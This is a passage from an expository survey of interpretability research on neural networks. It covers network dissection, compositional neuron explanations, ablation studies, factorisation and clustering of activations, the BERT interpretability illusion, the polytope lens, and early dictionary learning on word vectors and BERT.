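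The full rotation reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the work, reports repeating the full rotation ten times on each of two other networks, both of which lost detectors. It also suggests why Szegedy and colleagues had reached a different conclusion. The top images of a rotated axis for heads looked very consistent, but the axis had a lower IoU over the whole dataset than the best original unit for heads.

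Rotating a layer's values need not reduce accuracy, because the next layer can undo the rotation. The longer version of the paper also tested whether a network could learn to use the rotated values. The network started at 50.3% accuracy. Retraining its upper layers raised this to 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate even if one has far more interpretable units.

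The experiment is good evidence that training aligns labelled concepts with units much more often than chance would, but weaker evidence that units are the natural way to divide a layer, because it compares them only with random axes. In 256 dimensions, a random axis gives each unit a typical weight of 1/16, so it blends nearly all of them. Such an axis would probably score badly even if the best axes were quite different from the units. A unit also counts as a detector if it matches one concept, whatever else activates it, so mixed units can contribute to the original layer's lead.

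Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, found that whether rotation reduces the number of interpretable units depends on ReLU, the function that sets a unit's negative values to zero. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so if we reorder the units or multiply them by positive numbers before the ReLU, we can undo the change afterwards, but we can't generally undo a rotation. A standard ResNet-50 lost interpretable units under rotation, as AlexNet had. A version trained without the ReLU at the layer's output lost none, and ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no such function there, gained some. Both of these networks had far fewer interpretable units to begin with, but the difference in how they responded to rotation shows that individual units are special directions only in some layers.

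Another experiment in the longer version bears on superposition. If units are mixed because a layer has too few of them, a wider layer should have more units that each match a single concept. When Bau's group tripled the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 units, many more concepts had detectors, and the network's accuracy stayed about the same. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not significantly increase the number of concepts with detectors. The researchers suggest that the network may have reached a limit on how many concepts it can separate, or that separating more may not help scene recognition. Some new detectors may also have been missed because their concepts were not on the fixed list of labels.

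### What one label leaves out

A unit that scored 0.22 for cats and 0.18 for cars would appear in the results as a cat detector, just like a unit that responds only to cats. If no other unit had "car" as its best label, the layer would seem to have no car detector. Bau and colleagues knew that one unit could detect several concepts, but they kept only the top label to simplify their analysis. Some units pictured in the longer version of their paper responded to more than one kind of thing. In GoogLeNet, one responded to horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets.

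The one-label rule also misses concepts that are spread over many units. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) thought there must be many of these, because a network may need far more concepts for a complex scene than a layer usually has filters. The superposition hypothesis later started from the same mismatch.

For each of 682 concepts, Fong and Vedaldi learned a weight w_k for every filter in a layer and predicted the concept's region from the weighted sum:

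$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big).$$

Here A_k(x) is the filter's activation map, T_k is the same top-0.5% threshold as before, and the bracket is 1 where the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and positions where this value is above one half count as part of the region. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives back a single filter. In a second task, they learned weights to predict whether an image contained the concept anywhere.

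On images not used for training, the learned combination in AlexNet's last convolutional layer did at least as well as the best single filter for 76% of concepts in the first task and 88% in the second. Most failures involved concepts with few examples or very small objects. Fong and Vedaldi then relearned the weights using only the most important filters, much as Agrawal and colleagues had done. Accuracy in marking regions peaked at eight filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

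Combining filters also helped with ordinary examples. In many pictures of dogs, the best "dog" filter's activation never reached the threshold, so the filter marked nothing. The combination marked sensible regions even in many of the pictures where it scored low.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that filters are shared between concepts. About 15% of the filters in the first layer were the best single filter for at least 20 concepts, but some sharing was unavoidable because there were 10.7 concepts per filter in that layer. A filter that serves several concepts may also still represent one feature. For example, one filter in the last convolutional layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which can be described as the single feature "torso of a farm animal".

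The weights for a concept form a vector, which can be compared with other concepts' vectors like word vectors. "Dog" and "cat" had a cosine similarity of 0.81, and "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was closest to "sky", although the similarity was only 0.17. These vectors show which filters help to recognise a given concept, but to split a mixed unit we need a list of everything that excites a given filter.

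### Formulas instead of labels

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, still explained one neuron at a time but labeled each with a logical formula instead of a single concept. In the invented example, "cat OR car" covers 11,000 pixels, 3,500 of which are in the neuron's 5,000-pixel mask. Its IoU is 3,500 / (5,000 + 11,000 − 3,500) = 0.28, higher than that of either concept alone, so the explanation now includes the second meaning.

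There are far too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. It starts with the ten best single concepts, combines them with other concepts using AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons (2025)* points out that beam search can miss the best formula and offers an algorithm that always finds it.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" (2020) tested the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a scene classifier. It labeled each unit with a logical formula that combined concepts using AND, OR and NOT, and measured the overlap between the unit's activations and the formula as intersection over union (IoU). The mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Some increase was almost guaranteed, because the search could still choose shorter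 formulas when the limit was raised. The individual formulas are more persuasive than the average. Unit 106 had the single-concept label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its longest formula included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, and had an IoU of 0.17.

Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged 40 of them, or 31%, to be polysemantic. They sorted the other 88 into three groups:

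- For 50 units, the words in the formula were related in meaning, such as kinds of tower.
- For 28 units, the words seemed unrelated but the pictures had something in common. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" turned out to describe vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label.
- For ten units, the formula narrowed a concept, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

The 28 units in the second group show how much the figure of 31% depends on human judgement. From the formula alone, the unit for vertical rails looks as mixed as one for cats and cars, so someone had to notice the rails to tell them apart. Some of the 40 polysemantic units may respond to a common feature that nobody noticed, and some units judged meaningful may have a second trigger that the dataset doesn't label.

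### Five ranges of activation

All of these methods ignore 99% or more of a unit's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco used k-means to divide each unit's nonzero activations into five clusters. Because each activation is a single number, each cluster is a range of values. They then searched for the best three-concept formula for each range.

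Searching one range already took about an hour per unit, so searching five the same way would have been slow. The researchers sped up the search by using a few quick measurements, such as the size of the labelled regions, to compute an upper limit on each formula's IoU. They then skipped formulas that couldn't score high enough to be chosen. The average number of formulas needing a full calculation fell from 39,656 to 129, and the search time fell to under two minutes.

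For the last layer of ResNet-18, the results were as follows:

| Range of activation | Mean IoU | Units with an "unspecialised" formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The lowest activations have the highest IoU scores but the least informative explanations, so IoU alone is a poor way to rank explanations. A typical formula is "black OR blue OR grey", which applies to almost every image. The formulas for an untrained network are of this kind in every activation range, so La Rosa and colleagues treat them as the default for random activity.

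In the higher activation ranges, some units responded to more specific concepts as their activation rose. One responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Other units matched unrelated concepts in different ranges, such as unit 368, which matched windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of 128 units to be polysemantic over the full activation range, though they stress that this judgement is subjective.

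The 85% figure is much higher than Mu and Andreas's 31%, but testing more ranges gives more chances to find something unrelated. If each of five ranges independently had a 31% chance of looking mixed, 84% of units (1 − 0.69⁵) would have at least one mixed range. The 85% figure therefore doesn't show that weaker activations are more mixed than strong ones.

Dividing a unit's activation range also can't separate features that produce the same activation, like the faint cat and the clear car in the two-unit layer. Researchers later used activation ranges to split neurons in language models too.

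### Concepts missing from the list

A unit can only get a label that is in the dataset. Bau and colleagues acknowledged this from the start, and their examples include a unit labelled "crosswalk" that people described as "horizontal lines". Missing labels can make the count of mixed units too high or too low. A unit that detects only vertical rails looks mixed if the dataset has no "vertical rails" label, because its formula lists cradles and buses instead. The opposite error occurs when a unit responds to both cats and cars but looks clean because "car" is missing.

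Even when a suitable label exists, it may name the objects in the pictures rather than the property that activates the unit. The longer version tracked 256 units while a network trained on objects was retrained on scenes. The labels of 117 units changed, one of them from white dogs to waterfalls. For 96 of the 117, the shape, texture or colour stayed similar, so many of these units may have responded to much the same visual pattern throughout.

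Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, expanded the list to 1,825 concepts by replacing the hand-labelled regions with the output of a segmentation network, which marks objects and parts in any image. This also removed the need for labelled test images. But the segmentation network makes mistakes, with a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects, and it too can only mark concepts it was trained on. The need for marked regions also restricts the types of unit these methods can describe. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates methods for describing neurons in words, notes that network dissection and compositional explanations apply mainly to convolutional units.

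### Is a 9% overlap enough?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds the scores unimpressive. Even the best units shown in the original paper have an IoU of about 30%, and the cut-off of 0.04 is unexplained. Only a small fraction of the units in ResNet pass it, and up to 37 of those share the label "airplane". Bau and colleagues had said that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The stable ranking supports their comparisons between networks, but not the label of any particular unit.

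The threshold is part of the problem because it limits the size of a unit's mask. If "sky" covers 100,000 of a million pixels and the mask covers 5,000, the IoU cannot exceed 0.05, even if every pixel in the mask is sky. A low score for a large concept is therefore weak evidence about whether the unit responds to other things.

Bau and colleagues' 2020 paper describes a low-scoring unit that still carries a lot of information. Unit 150 in a VGG-16 scene classifier matched aeroplanes with an IoU of only 9%. They used its peak activation to separate the two aeroplane classes in ImageNet from the other 998 and got a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. But balanced accuracy weights the two groups equally, even though aeroplanes are rare. If the unit were right about 85.6% of each group and all classes were equally large, only about 1% of the images it flagged would show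 aeroplanes.

Gale, Martin and colleagues made this kind of objection in detail in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020). They examined a unit in AlexNet and found that 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were Monarch butterflies. Those 59 were about 5% of the 1,241 correctly classified Monarchs in the dataset, and 72 others didn't activate the unit at all. They also plotted the responses of three units, each from a different network, with the highest network-dissection scores for "bus". On average, buses activated these units more than other things did, but the responses to buses and to other things overlapped a great deal.

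Gale and colleagues concluded that these networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They conceded that this conclusion depends partly on how strictly one defines "detector", and that units may respond to some unknown feature that is more common in one class. For example, a unit for bus windows would respond to many things that aren't buses but still represent one feature. Their test is therefore stronger evidence against the labels than against the idea that each unit has a single meaning.

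### Removing units

The original network dissection tested only whether a unit is active when a concept is present, but such a unit may have no effect on the network's output. For a unit to represent a concept, Freiesleben therefore also requires that removing it impairs what the network does with that concept.

Other researchers had already claimed that highly selective units contribute little to accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation (2018)* argued that averages over all classes hide these units' effect. Removing one unit from a scene classifier lowered its overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Freiesleben was unconvinced because the typical loss for a class was only about 8%.

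In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed units in groups. They worked with the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 scene classifier and removed a unit by setting its output to zero, without retraining. For each scene class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt accuracy on the training images, then tested on other images. The task was to tell the class from all others, so guessing gives 50%. These were the results for "ski resort":

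| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

The four most important units had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing the top 20 lowered the network's accuracy over all 365 classes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. Other classes followed the same pattern. On average, removing a class's top 20 units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

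The network clearly relies on a few units for each class. It is harder to tell whether the concepts in their labels are the reason, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much removing them reduced accuracy and looked at the labels afterwards. Units that were important to many classes did match concepts better. But setting a mixed unit to zero removes all its features at once. If removing a unit that responds to both cats and cars made the network worse at recognising streets, we couldn't tell from the experiment whether losing the cat feature contributed.

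Mu and Andreas tested their formulas by editing the input instead. The unit for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole". Colouring the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto", both in the network they had studied and in several others. They also applied the method to a language network that judged whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. One unit responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence. Changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" made the network wrongly predict a contradiction. They chose these examples by hand and cautioned against treating the formulas as proof of cause and effect.

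The most direct test of the labels used a network that generates pictures of churches. Bau and colleagues chose units by their IoU with a concept, then changed them and observed the output. Removing the 20 units that best matched "tree" reduced the area of trees by 53.3% and left the buildings intact, including walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings but almost never to the sky. The labeled units therefore do help to draw trees and doors, though nearly half of the tree area remained without the "tree" units.

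## Factorising and clustering activations, 2018–2022

Network dissection requires a list of concepts and is based on the assumption that single units are worth labelling. Between 2018 and 2022, several groups of researchers worked without either. Some factorised the activation vectors of a whole layer into additive parts, and others clustered the vectors. They interpreted the parts or clusters only after finding them.

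### Splitting a table of activations into additive parts

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) starts from a table with no negative entries, such as the outputs of a layer that ends in ReLU. Suppose three units have these values at four positions in an image:

| Position | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Amount of pattern (2, 1, 0) | Amount of pattern (1, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
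| B | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 1 is active everywhere, so we learn little from it alone. But every row is a sum of two patterns, which we can call "cat" (2, 1, 0) and "car" (1, 0, 2). At position D, unit 1's value of 3 is the sum of 2 from the cat pattern and 1 from the car pattern.

NMF finds the patterns and the amounts together. If V is the table of activations, it looks for a table W of amounts and a table H of patterns, neither with negative entries, that minimise ‖V − WH‖². A common algorithm starts from random positive numbers and alternates between two updates, applied entry by entry:

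$$H \leftarrow H \circ \frac{W^{\top}V}{W^{\top}WH}, \qquad W \leftarrow W \circ \frac{VH^{\top}}{WHH^{\top}} .$$

Each update multiplies non-negative numbers by non-negative numbers, so no entry can turn negative. The error never rises, but the algorithm, like k-means, may stop before it reaches the best solution.

The ban on negative numbers determines which patterns NMF finds. Without it, the patterns (3, 1, 2) and (1, 1, −2), which are "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", would fit the table just as well. Position A, for example, would be half of the first plus half of the second. NMF rules out the second pattern because it contains −2. The cat and car patterns are then the only exact solution for this table, apart from their scale, because positions A, B and C each contain only one of the two. If every position contained some of both, other non-negative patterns would fit too.

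### Six groups instead of a hundred thousand numbers

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, used NMF to show what the image classifier GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) detects in a picture. They described a layer's output as a cube of numbers, with two axes for position and one for the units. They found every simple way of slicing the cube unsatisfactory, because the vector at one position mixes all the concepts detected there, a unit's total over all positions omits where it was active, and there are too many individual numbers to look at.

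They therefore flattened the cube into a table, with a row for each position and a column for each unit, and factorised it into a few groups. Each group has a pattern of units, which they turned into a synthetic image, and a map of where in the picture the pattern occurs. With 14 × 14 positions, 500 units and six groups, this replaces 98,000 numbers with 4,176. A group's effect on a class score is easy to estimate because, to a first approximation, it is the sum of the effects of the activations in the group.

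The groups describe only one picture. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues said that reusing them on another image wouldn't be effective, so each image needs its own factorisation. This limits what NMF can reveal about a mixed unit. In a picture of a cat with no car, NMF can't separate the unit's response to cats from its response to cars, because only the response to cats occurs. The researchers mentioned "poly-semantic" neurons that respond to both cats and cars, and suggested rotating the axes to separate the meanings, but didn't try it.

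They also reported, from experience rather than measurement, that groups from NMF seemed more independent and meaningful than groups from factorisations that allow negative numbers, although the NMF groups reproduce the activations less efficiently. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) later brought factorisation back for language models in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, using a version that allows some negative entries.

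### ACE: clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, wanted concepts that apply to a whole class of images. Their method, ACE, clusters pieces of pictures:

1. Take 50 images of a class and cut each into segments of similar colour and texture, at three levels of detail (15, 50 and 80 segments). This gives 7,250 segments, from patches of texture to whole objects.
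2. Enlarge each segment to the size of a full image, fill the rest with grey, and run it through the network. The researchers used Inception-V3 and recorded the activations in a late layer.
3. Divide the activations into 25 clusters with k-means and keep the 40 segments nearest each centre.
4. Discard clusters that are very small or come from only a few images.
5. Score how much each remaining cluster matters to the class.

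The score comes from an earlier method called TCAV. It represents a concept by a direction v in activation space that points towards the concept's examples. If s(x) is the class score for image x, and ∇s(x) is its gradient with respect to the layer's activations, then

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of class images with } \nabla s(x)\cdot v > 0}{\text{number of class images}} .$$

A score of 0.9 means that a small step towards the concept would raise the class score for 90% of the images, regardless of the size of the rise.

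Ghorbani and colleagues tested the clusters on about 30 people. In the first test, participants saw six image segments and had to find the one that didn't belong. They got 99% right for ACE's clusters and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. In the second, they chose between four segments from one cluster and four random segments from the same class, and picked the cluster as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% gave the most common word or a synonym, and 77% gave one of the two most common. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

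Scores on the first two tests were near the maximum for both kinds of concept, so the tests were too easy to distinguish good clusters from excellent ones. They also covered only the segments that remained after ACE had discarded at least 86% of them. The one-word descriptions are more informative. People nearly always saw that the segments belonged together but often disagreed about what they had in common.

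The clusters affected the network's classifications. On 1,000 new images, removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had got right. The researchers also scattered examples of a class's four most important concepts at random over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly, whereas random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. Some of the concepts were unexpected. The most important one for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images the researchers checked contained a jersey.

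ACE, like Wang and colleagues' clustering of vehicle parts, needs a separate set of clusters for every class and splits things that people would keep together. For one class it returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues didn't know whether the network represented the three differently or the clustering had divided one concept. They also found a few incoherent clusters, though never among a class's five most important.

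### A thousand clusters of words in BERT

BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, computes a new vector for every word in every sentence, so researchers can cluster the occurrences of all words together instead of one word at a time. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) did this for all 12 of BERT's layers in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*.

They used agglomerative clustering, which builds clusters from the bottom up. Every vector starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total squared distance from the cluster centres. For clusters a and b, with n_a and n_b members and centres μ_a and μ_b, the increase is

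$$\frac{n_a n_b}{n_a+n_b}\,\lVert \mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^2 .$$

The result is a tree in which each cluster has a nearest relative. The researchers stopped at 1,000 clusters, a number they chose by hand after two standard selection methods gave unreliable results.

The method needs about 400 GB of memory for 200,000 vectors, so they kept only about 210,000 word occurrences from 250,000 sentences of news. They dropped grammatical words such as "the", words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times. The last rule probably removed most of the common ambiguous words, like "tie" and "suit", that earlier researchers had tried to split.

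Three people then examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences in which the words occurred. They judged 243 (87.1%) to be meaningful. They also looked at 187 pairs of neighbouring clusters in the tree and found that 142 formed a meaningful group when merged. Of the 174 labels they used, 152 concerned meaning, 11 spelling, 10 word forms and one position in the sentence.

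Many concepts were finer than the categories in any standard list. BERT separated decimal numbers used as percentages from those used for sums of money, and the two clusters were neighbours in the tree. Other clusters contained places in Germany, ice hockey terms, sea animals and characters from *Game of Thrones*. One cluster grouped "mothers", "granny" and "aunt" with "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny", even where the sentence did not indicate anyone's sex. Dalvi and colleagues took this as evidence that BERT had learned bias from its training text.

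The 87.1% depends on a generous definition of "meaningful". A cluster counted if its words shared any property, including a hyphen or a capital letter. The annotators also didn't judge random groups of words for comparison. They agreed well, each matching the final decision on 92% of clusters on average, but since most clusters were meaningful, someone who always answered "yes" would have scored nearly as well. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

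The researchers also compared the clusters automatically with existing categories, counting a match if at least 90% of a cluster's words had the same tag. In the last layer, 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech and 23% matched a pattern of capital letters. Merging the parts of speech into nine broad categories raised the part-of-speech matches to 50%. At the input, many clusters grouped words that shared a string of letters. These clusters became rarer in later layers, while clusters based on grammar became more common.

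Two of Dalvi and colleagues' findings matter for other clustering methods. First, they got poor results when they assigned new words to the cluster with the nearest centre, which they attributed to the clusters being irregular rather than round. K-means and the simplest mixture models assume round clusters. A trained classifier did better, with a precision of 75%, and by accepting only its most confident answers they labelled almost a million more words. Second, many clusters needed several labels at once, such as "first name", "German", "footballer" and "first word of the sentence". Such a cluster represents a combination of features, so "German" has no component of its own.

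*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) later used the same clustering to explain individual predictions. Different facets of the word "trump" fell into separate clusters.

### The same neuron, a different meaning in each dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, had started from single neurons in the same model. They took the 768-number vector that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence and looked for the sentences that gave each number its highest values. For neuron 221, what the top sentences had in common depended on the dataset. In a set of questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In a set of sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

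To find out how common this was, the researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and recorded any pattern they saw. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not which kind of set they had.

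| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns were therefore mostly real, in that the sentences shared something. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different ones across the four datasets.

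Random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as neurons, as Szegedy and colleagues had reported for image models. Bau and colleagues, however, had found random directions less meaningful than neurons when they rotated a layer of an image classifier. One likely reason for the difference is that BERT applies no function like ReLU to each number at this point, so little distinguishes individual neurons from other directions. Another is that the annotators, like Szegedy and colleagues, saw only the examples with the highest activations.

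Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes. The first is that each dataset occupies its own part of activation space. A linear classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from with high accuracy. For example, if questions about songs lie near (0.9, 0.7) and sentences that begin with dates lie near (0.9, −0.7), both groups have high values on the first axis. Each can therefore supply the top sentences for neuron 1, though they have nothing else in common. In 768 dimensions, sentences with high values on one axis can still differ on the other 767.

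The second cause explains why there is a pattern at all. Sentences with similar meanings have nearby vectors, so if one song question lies far out in some direction, its neighbours probably do too. The top ten sentences then look coherent even if the direction represents nothing. To test this, the researchers compared each top sentence's similarity to its nearest neighbours in the full space with its similarity to the other top sentences. If the top sentences are a local cluster, the two distributions should overlap. The average overlap was small, but it was larger for directions with a pattern (0.026) than for those without (0.010).

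The third cause is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

Unusual sentences explained only part of the illusion. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top-ten places. The illusion remained when the researchers left out that 1%, and even when they left out the most distant 10%.

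Some directions in BERT did have a consistent meaning across all four datasets. The researchers divided each dataset into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. Chance would produce this pattern for 1.7% of neuron–word pairs in a single dataset, but it appeared for 23% to 30%. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce. Most of the words were very common, such as "can", "is" and "that". Listing the sentences that activate a neuron most is a poor way to find these directions, since each sentence contains many concepts and the most obvious one may be irrelevant.

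The paper recommends testing every interpretation on several datasets. This advice applies to any method that labels a unit, direction or dictionary atom by its top examples, including Nguyen and colleagues' sorting of photographs. Merging the datasets may not help. When a neuron's top ten sentences from two datasets were compared, their activation ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every sentence on one list activated the neuron more strongly than every sentence on the other, so a merged top ten would have completely hidden the second list's pattern.

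Clusters are somewhat less exposed to the illusion because two sentences in the same small cluster are close in all 768 coordinates, not just along one direction. But a cluster's labels still come from one dataset, and Dalvi and colleagues used news text.

### Regions instead of directions

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues argued that directions are the wrong thing to interpret. Doubling an activation vector often changes its meaning in a real network, which shouldn't happen if direction carries the meaning and length only the strength. When they scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar, for example, the network classified it as a cheetah.

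Scaling a layer's input can change the direction of its output, because ReLU switches units on and off. For example, a layer might have two inputs, x and y, and two units, max(0, x − y) and max(0, x + y − 1). The input (0.4, 0.2) gives (0.2, 0), with only the first unit on. Doubling it to (0.8, 0.4) gives (0.4, 0.2), with both units on. The two inputs have the same direction but the outputs don't, so later layers may process them differently.

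Each unit cuts the input space in two along a line, or a hyperplane in more dimensions. Together the cuts divide the space into regions with flat sides, called polytopes. Within each region the same units are on, so the network is a linear map plus a constant. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) had already proved that all inputs with the same on/off pattern form one such region, and that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units.

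Black and colleagues named each region by its on/off pattern, a string of zeros and ones called a spline code. In the example, the code changes from 10 to 11. Regions whose codes differ in only a few places usually transform their inputs in similar ways, so the researchers proposed that a feature is a group of neighbouring regions. A mixed direction would then pass through several groups, each with its own meaning.

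The first of three predictions in "Interpreting Neural Networks Through the Polytope Lens" (2022) was that regions of activation space have a single meaning where directions have several. The researchers clustered activations from InceptionV1 and from GPT-2 small, an early language model, using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups. They inspected the clusters and judged that most had one meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Clustering the spline codes, which record only which units are on, also worked, and one of the resulting clusters contained "http" and "https".

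This is weak evidence for polytopes in particular because, as the researchers acknowledged, any method that groups sufficiently close vectors should give clusters with one meaning. They ran NMF on a layer of GPT-2 small and found that the 64 directions it produced also largely had single meanings, across many regions. They concluded that both models use directions to some extent.

The second prediction was that more boundaries lie between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To measure boundary density, the researchers counted the differences between two images' spline codes and divided by the distance between their activation vectors. Boundaries were only slightly denser between images of different classes. The gap grew towards the network's output and was absent in an untrained network.

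The third was that scaling a vector changes its class where it crosses many boundaries. This was only partly right. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the vector and zero, so they may mark how far one can shrink a vector before its meaning breaks down. But when the researchers enlarged vectors, the class often changed where there were few boundaries.

### How many components, and how many at once

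To separate features in superposition, a method needs more components than units and has to let several be active at once. None of these methods did both:

| Method | More components than units? | Several active at once? |
|---|---|---|
| NMF | Possible, but of no use without a further constraint | Yes |
| ACE | Possible, though it used only 25 clusters per class | No, one per segment |
| Clusters of BERT's word vectors | Yes, 1,000 clusters for 768 units | No, one per word |
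| Polytopes | Yes, exponentially many | No, one per activation vector |

NMF's objective limits the number of useful groups to the number of units. With that many groups, NMF can already make each unit its own group and reproduce the table perfectly, so more groups can't reduce the error. Extra groups become useful only with a penalty that favours few active groups per position, which turns NMF into a form of sparse coding. ACE partly avoids its own limit because its segments overlap, so a wheel can be in one cluster and the whole van that contains it in another.

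Black and colleagues conceded that allowing only one active element "clearly isn't optimal", but they also defended clustering. Each combination of interfering features may switch different units on and off. If so, "cat and car" may behave like a feature of its own in later layers, and a cluster for the combination records something that a list of its two parts leaves out. They didn't test how often this happens. They suggested that future work learn a large dictionary of the spline codes instead of clustering them.

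## How sparse dictionaries became the standard, 2021–2024

Researchers first applied dictionary learning to modern language models because they wanted a better way to examine what a vector contains. The argument that these models needed the method, because their layers hold more features than units, came later and changed the method's purpose.

### From word vectors to BERT

Arora and colleagues had limited each word to five atoms. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) thought no fixed limit would suit all words, because words differ in the number and strength of their components. In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, they replaced the limit with a penalty on the total weight, allowed only non-negative weights, and learned 1,000 atoms for word vectors of 300 dimensions. The main atoms for "apple" were technology, fruit, dessert and living things.

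The atoms also reflected the training text. "King" had an atom for bedding when the vectors came from web pages, which often mention king-size beds, but not when they came from Wikipedia. Adding four times the "vehicle" atom to "hospital" gave a vector whose nearest word was "ambulance". The researchers could not identify a meaning for just under 10% of the atoms.

Several atoms often shared one meaning, such as the past tense, so Zhang and colleagues grouped atoms that tended to be active for the same words. They then used the groups to filter answers to analogy questions. For example, a word could complete "man is to woman as king is to what" only if it scored higher on the "female" group than the male words in that set of questions did. This raised accuracy from 72.7% to 78.0% for GloVe vectors. Part of the gain may come from the other questions in the set, which the filter uses and ordinary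 vector arithmetic doesn't.

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied the method to BERT. They were dissatisfied with the usual technique of training a classifier to find parts of speech or other known categories in a layer, because it can only confirm categories that researchers already have in mind. BERT is a transformer, a type of network in which each layer adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it. What layer 2 adds can still be present in layer 10, so the researchers learned a single dictionary for the vectors of all 12 layers.

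One of their atoms responded to the word "left". At the input, it was equally active for every use of the word, but by layer 4 it was active mainly when "left" was the past tense of "leave". A classifier using only this atom's weight in layer 4 identified the verb with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5. A BERT model trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3, but the classifier's task was easier because it was fitted to one word.

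Other atoms matched patterns that few people would have thought to look for. One matched a measurement repeated in a different unit, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". In layer 10, 95.5% of the 200 examples that activated this atom most strongly had this pattern, compared with none in layer 6.

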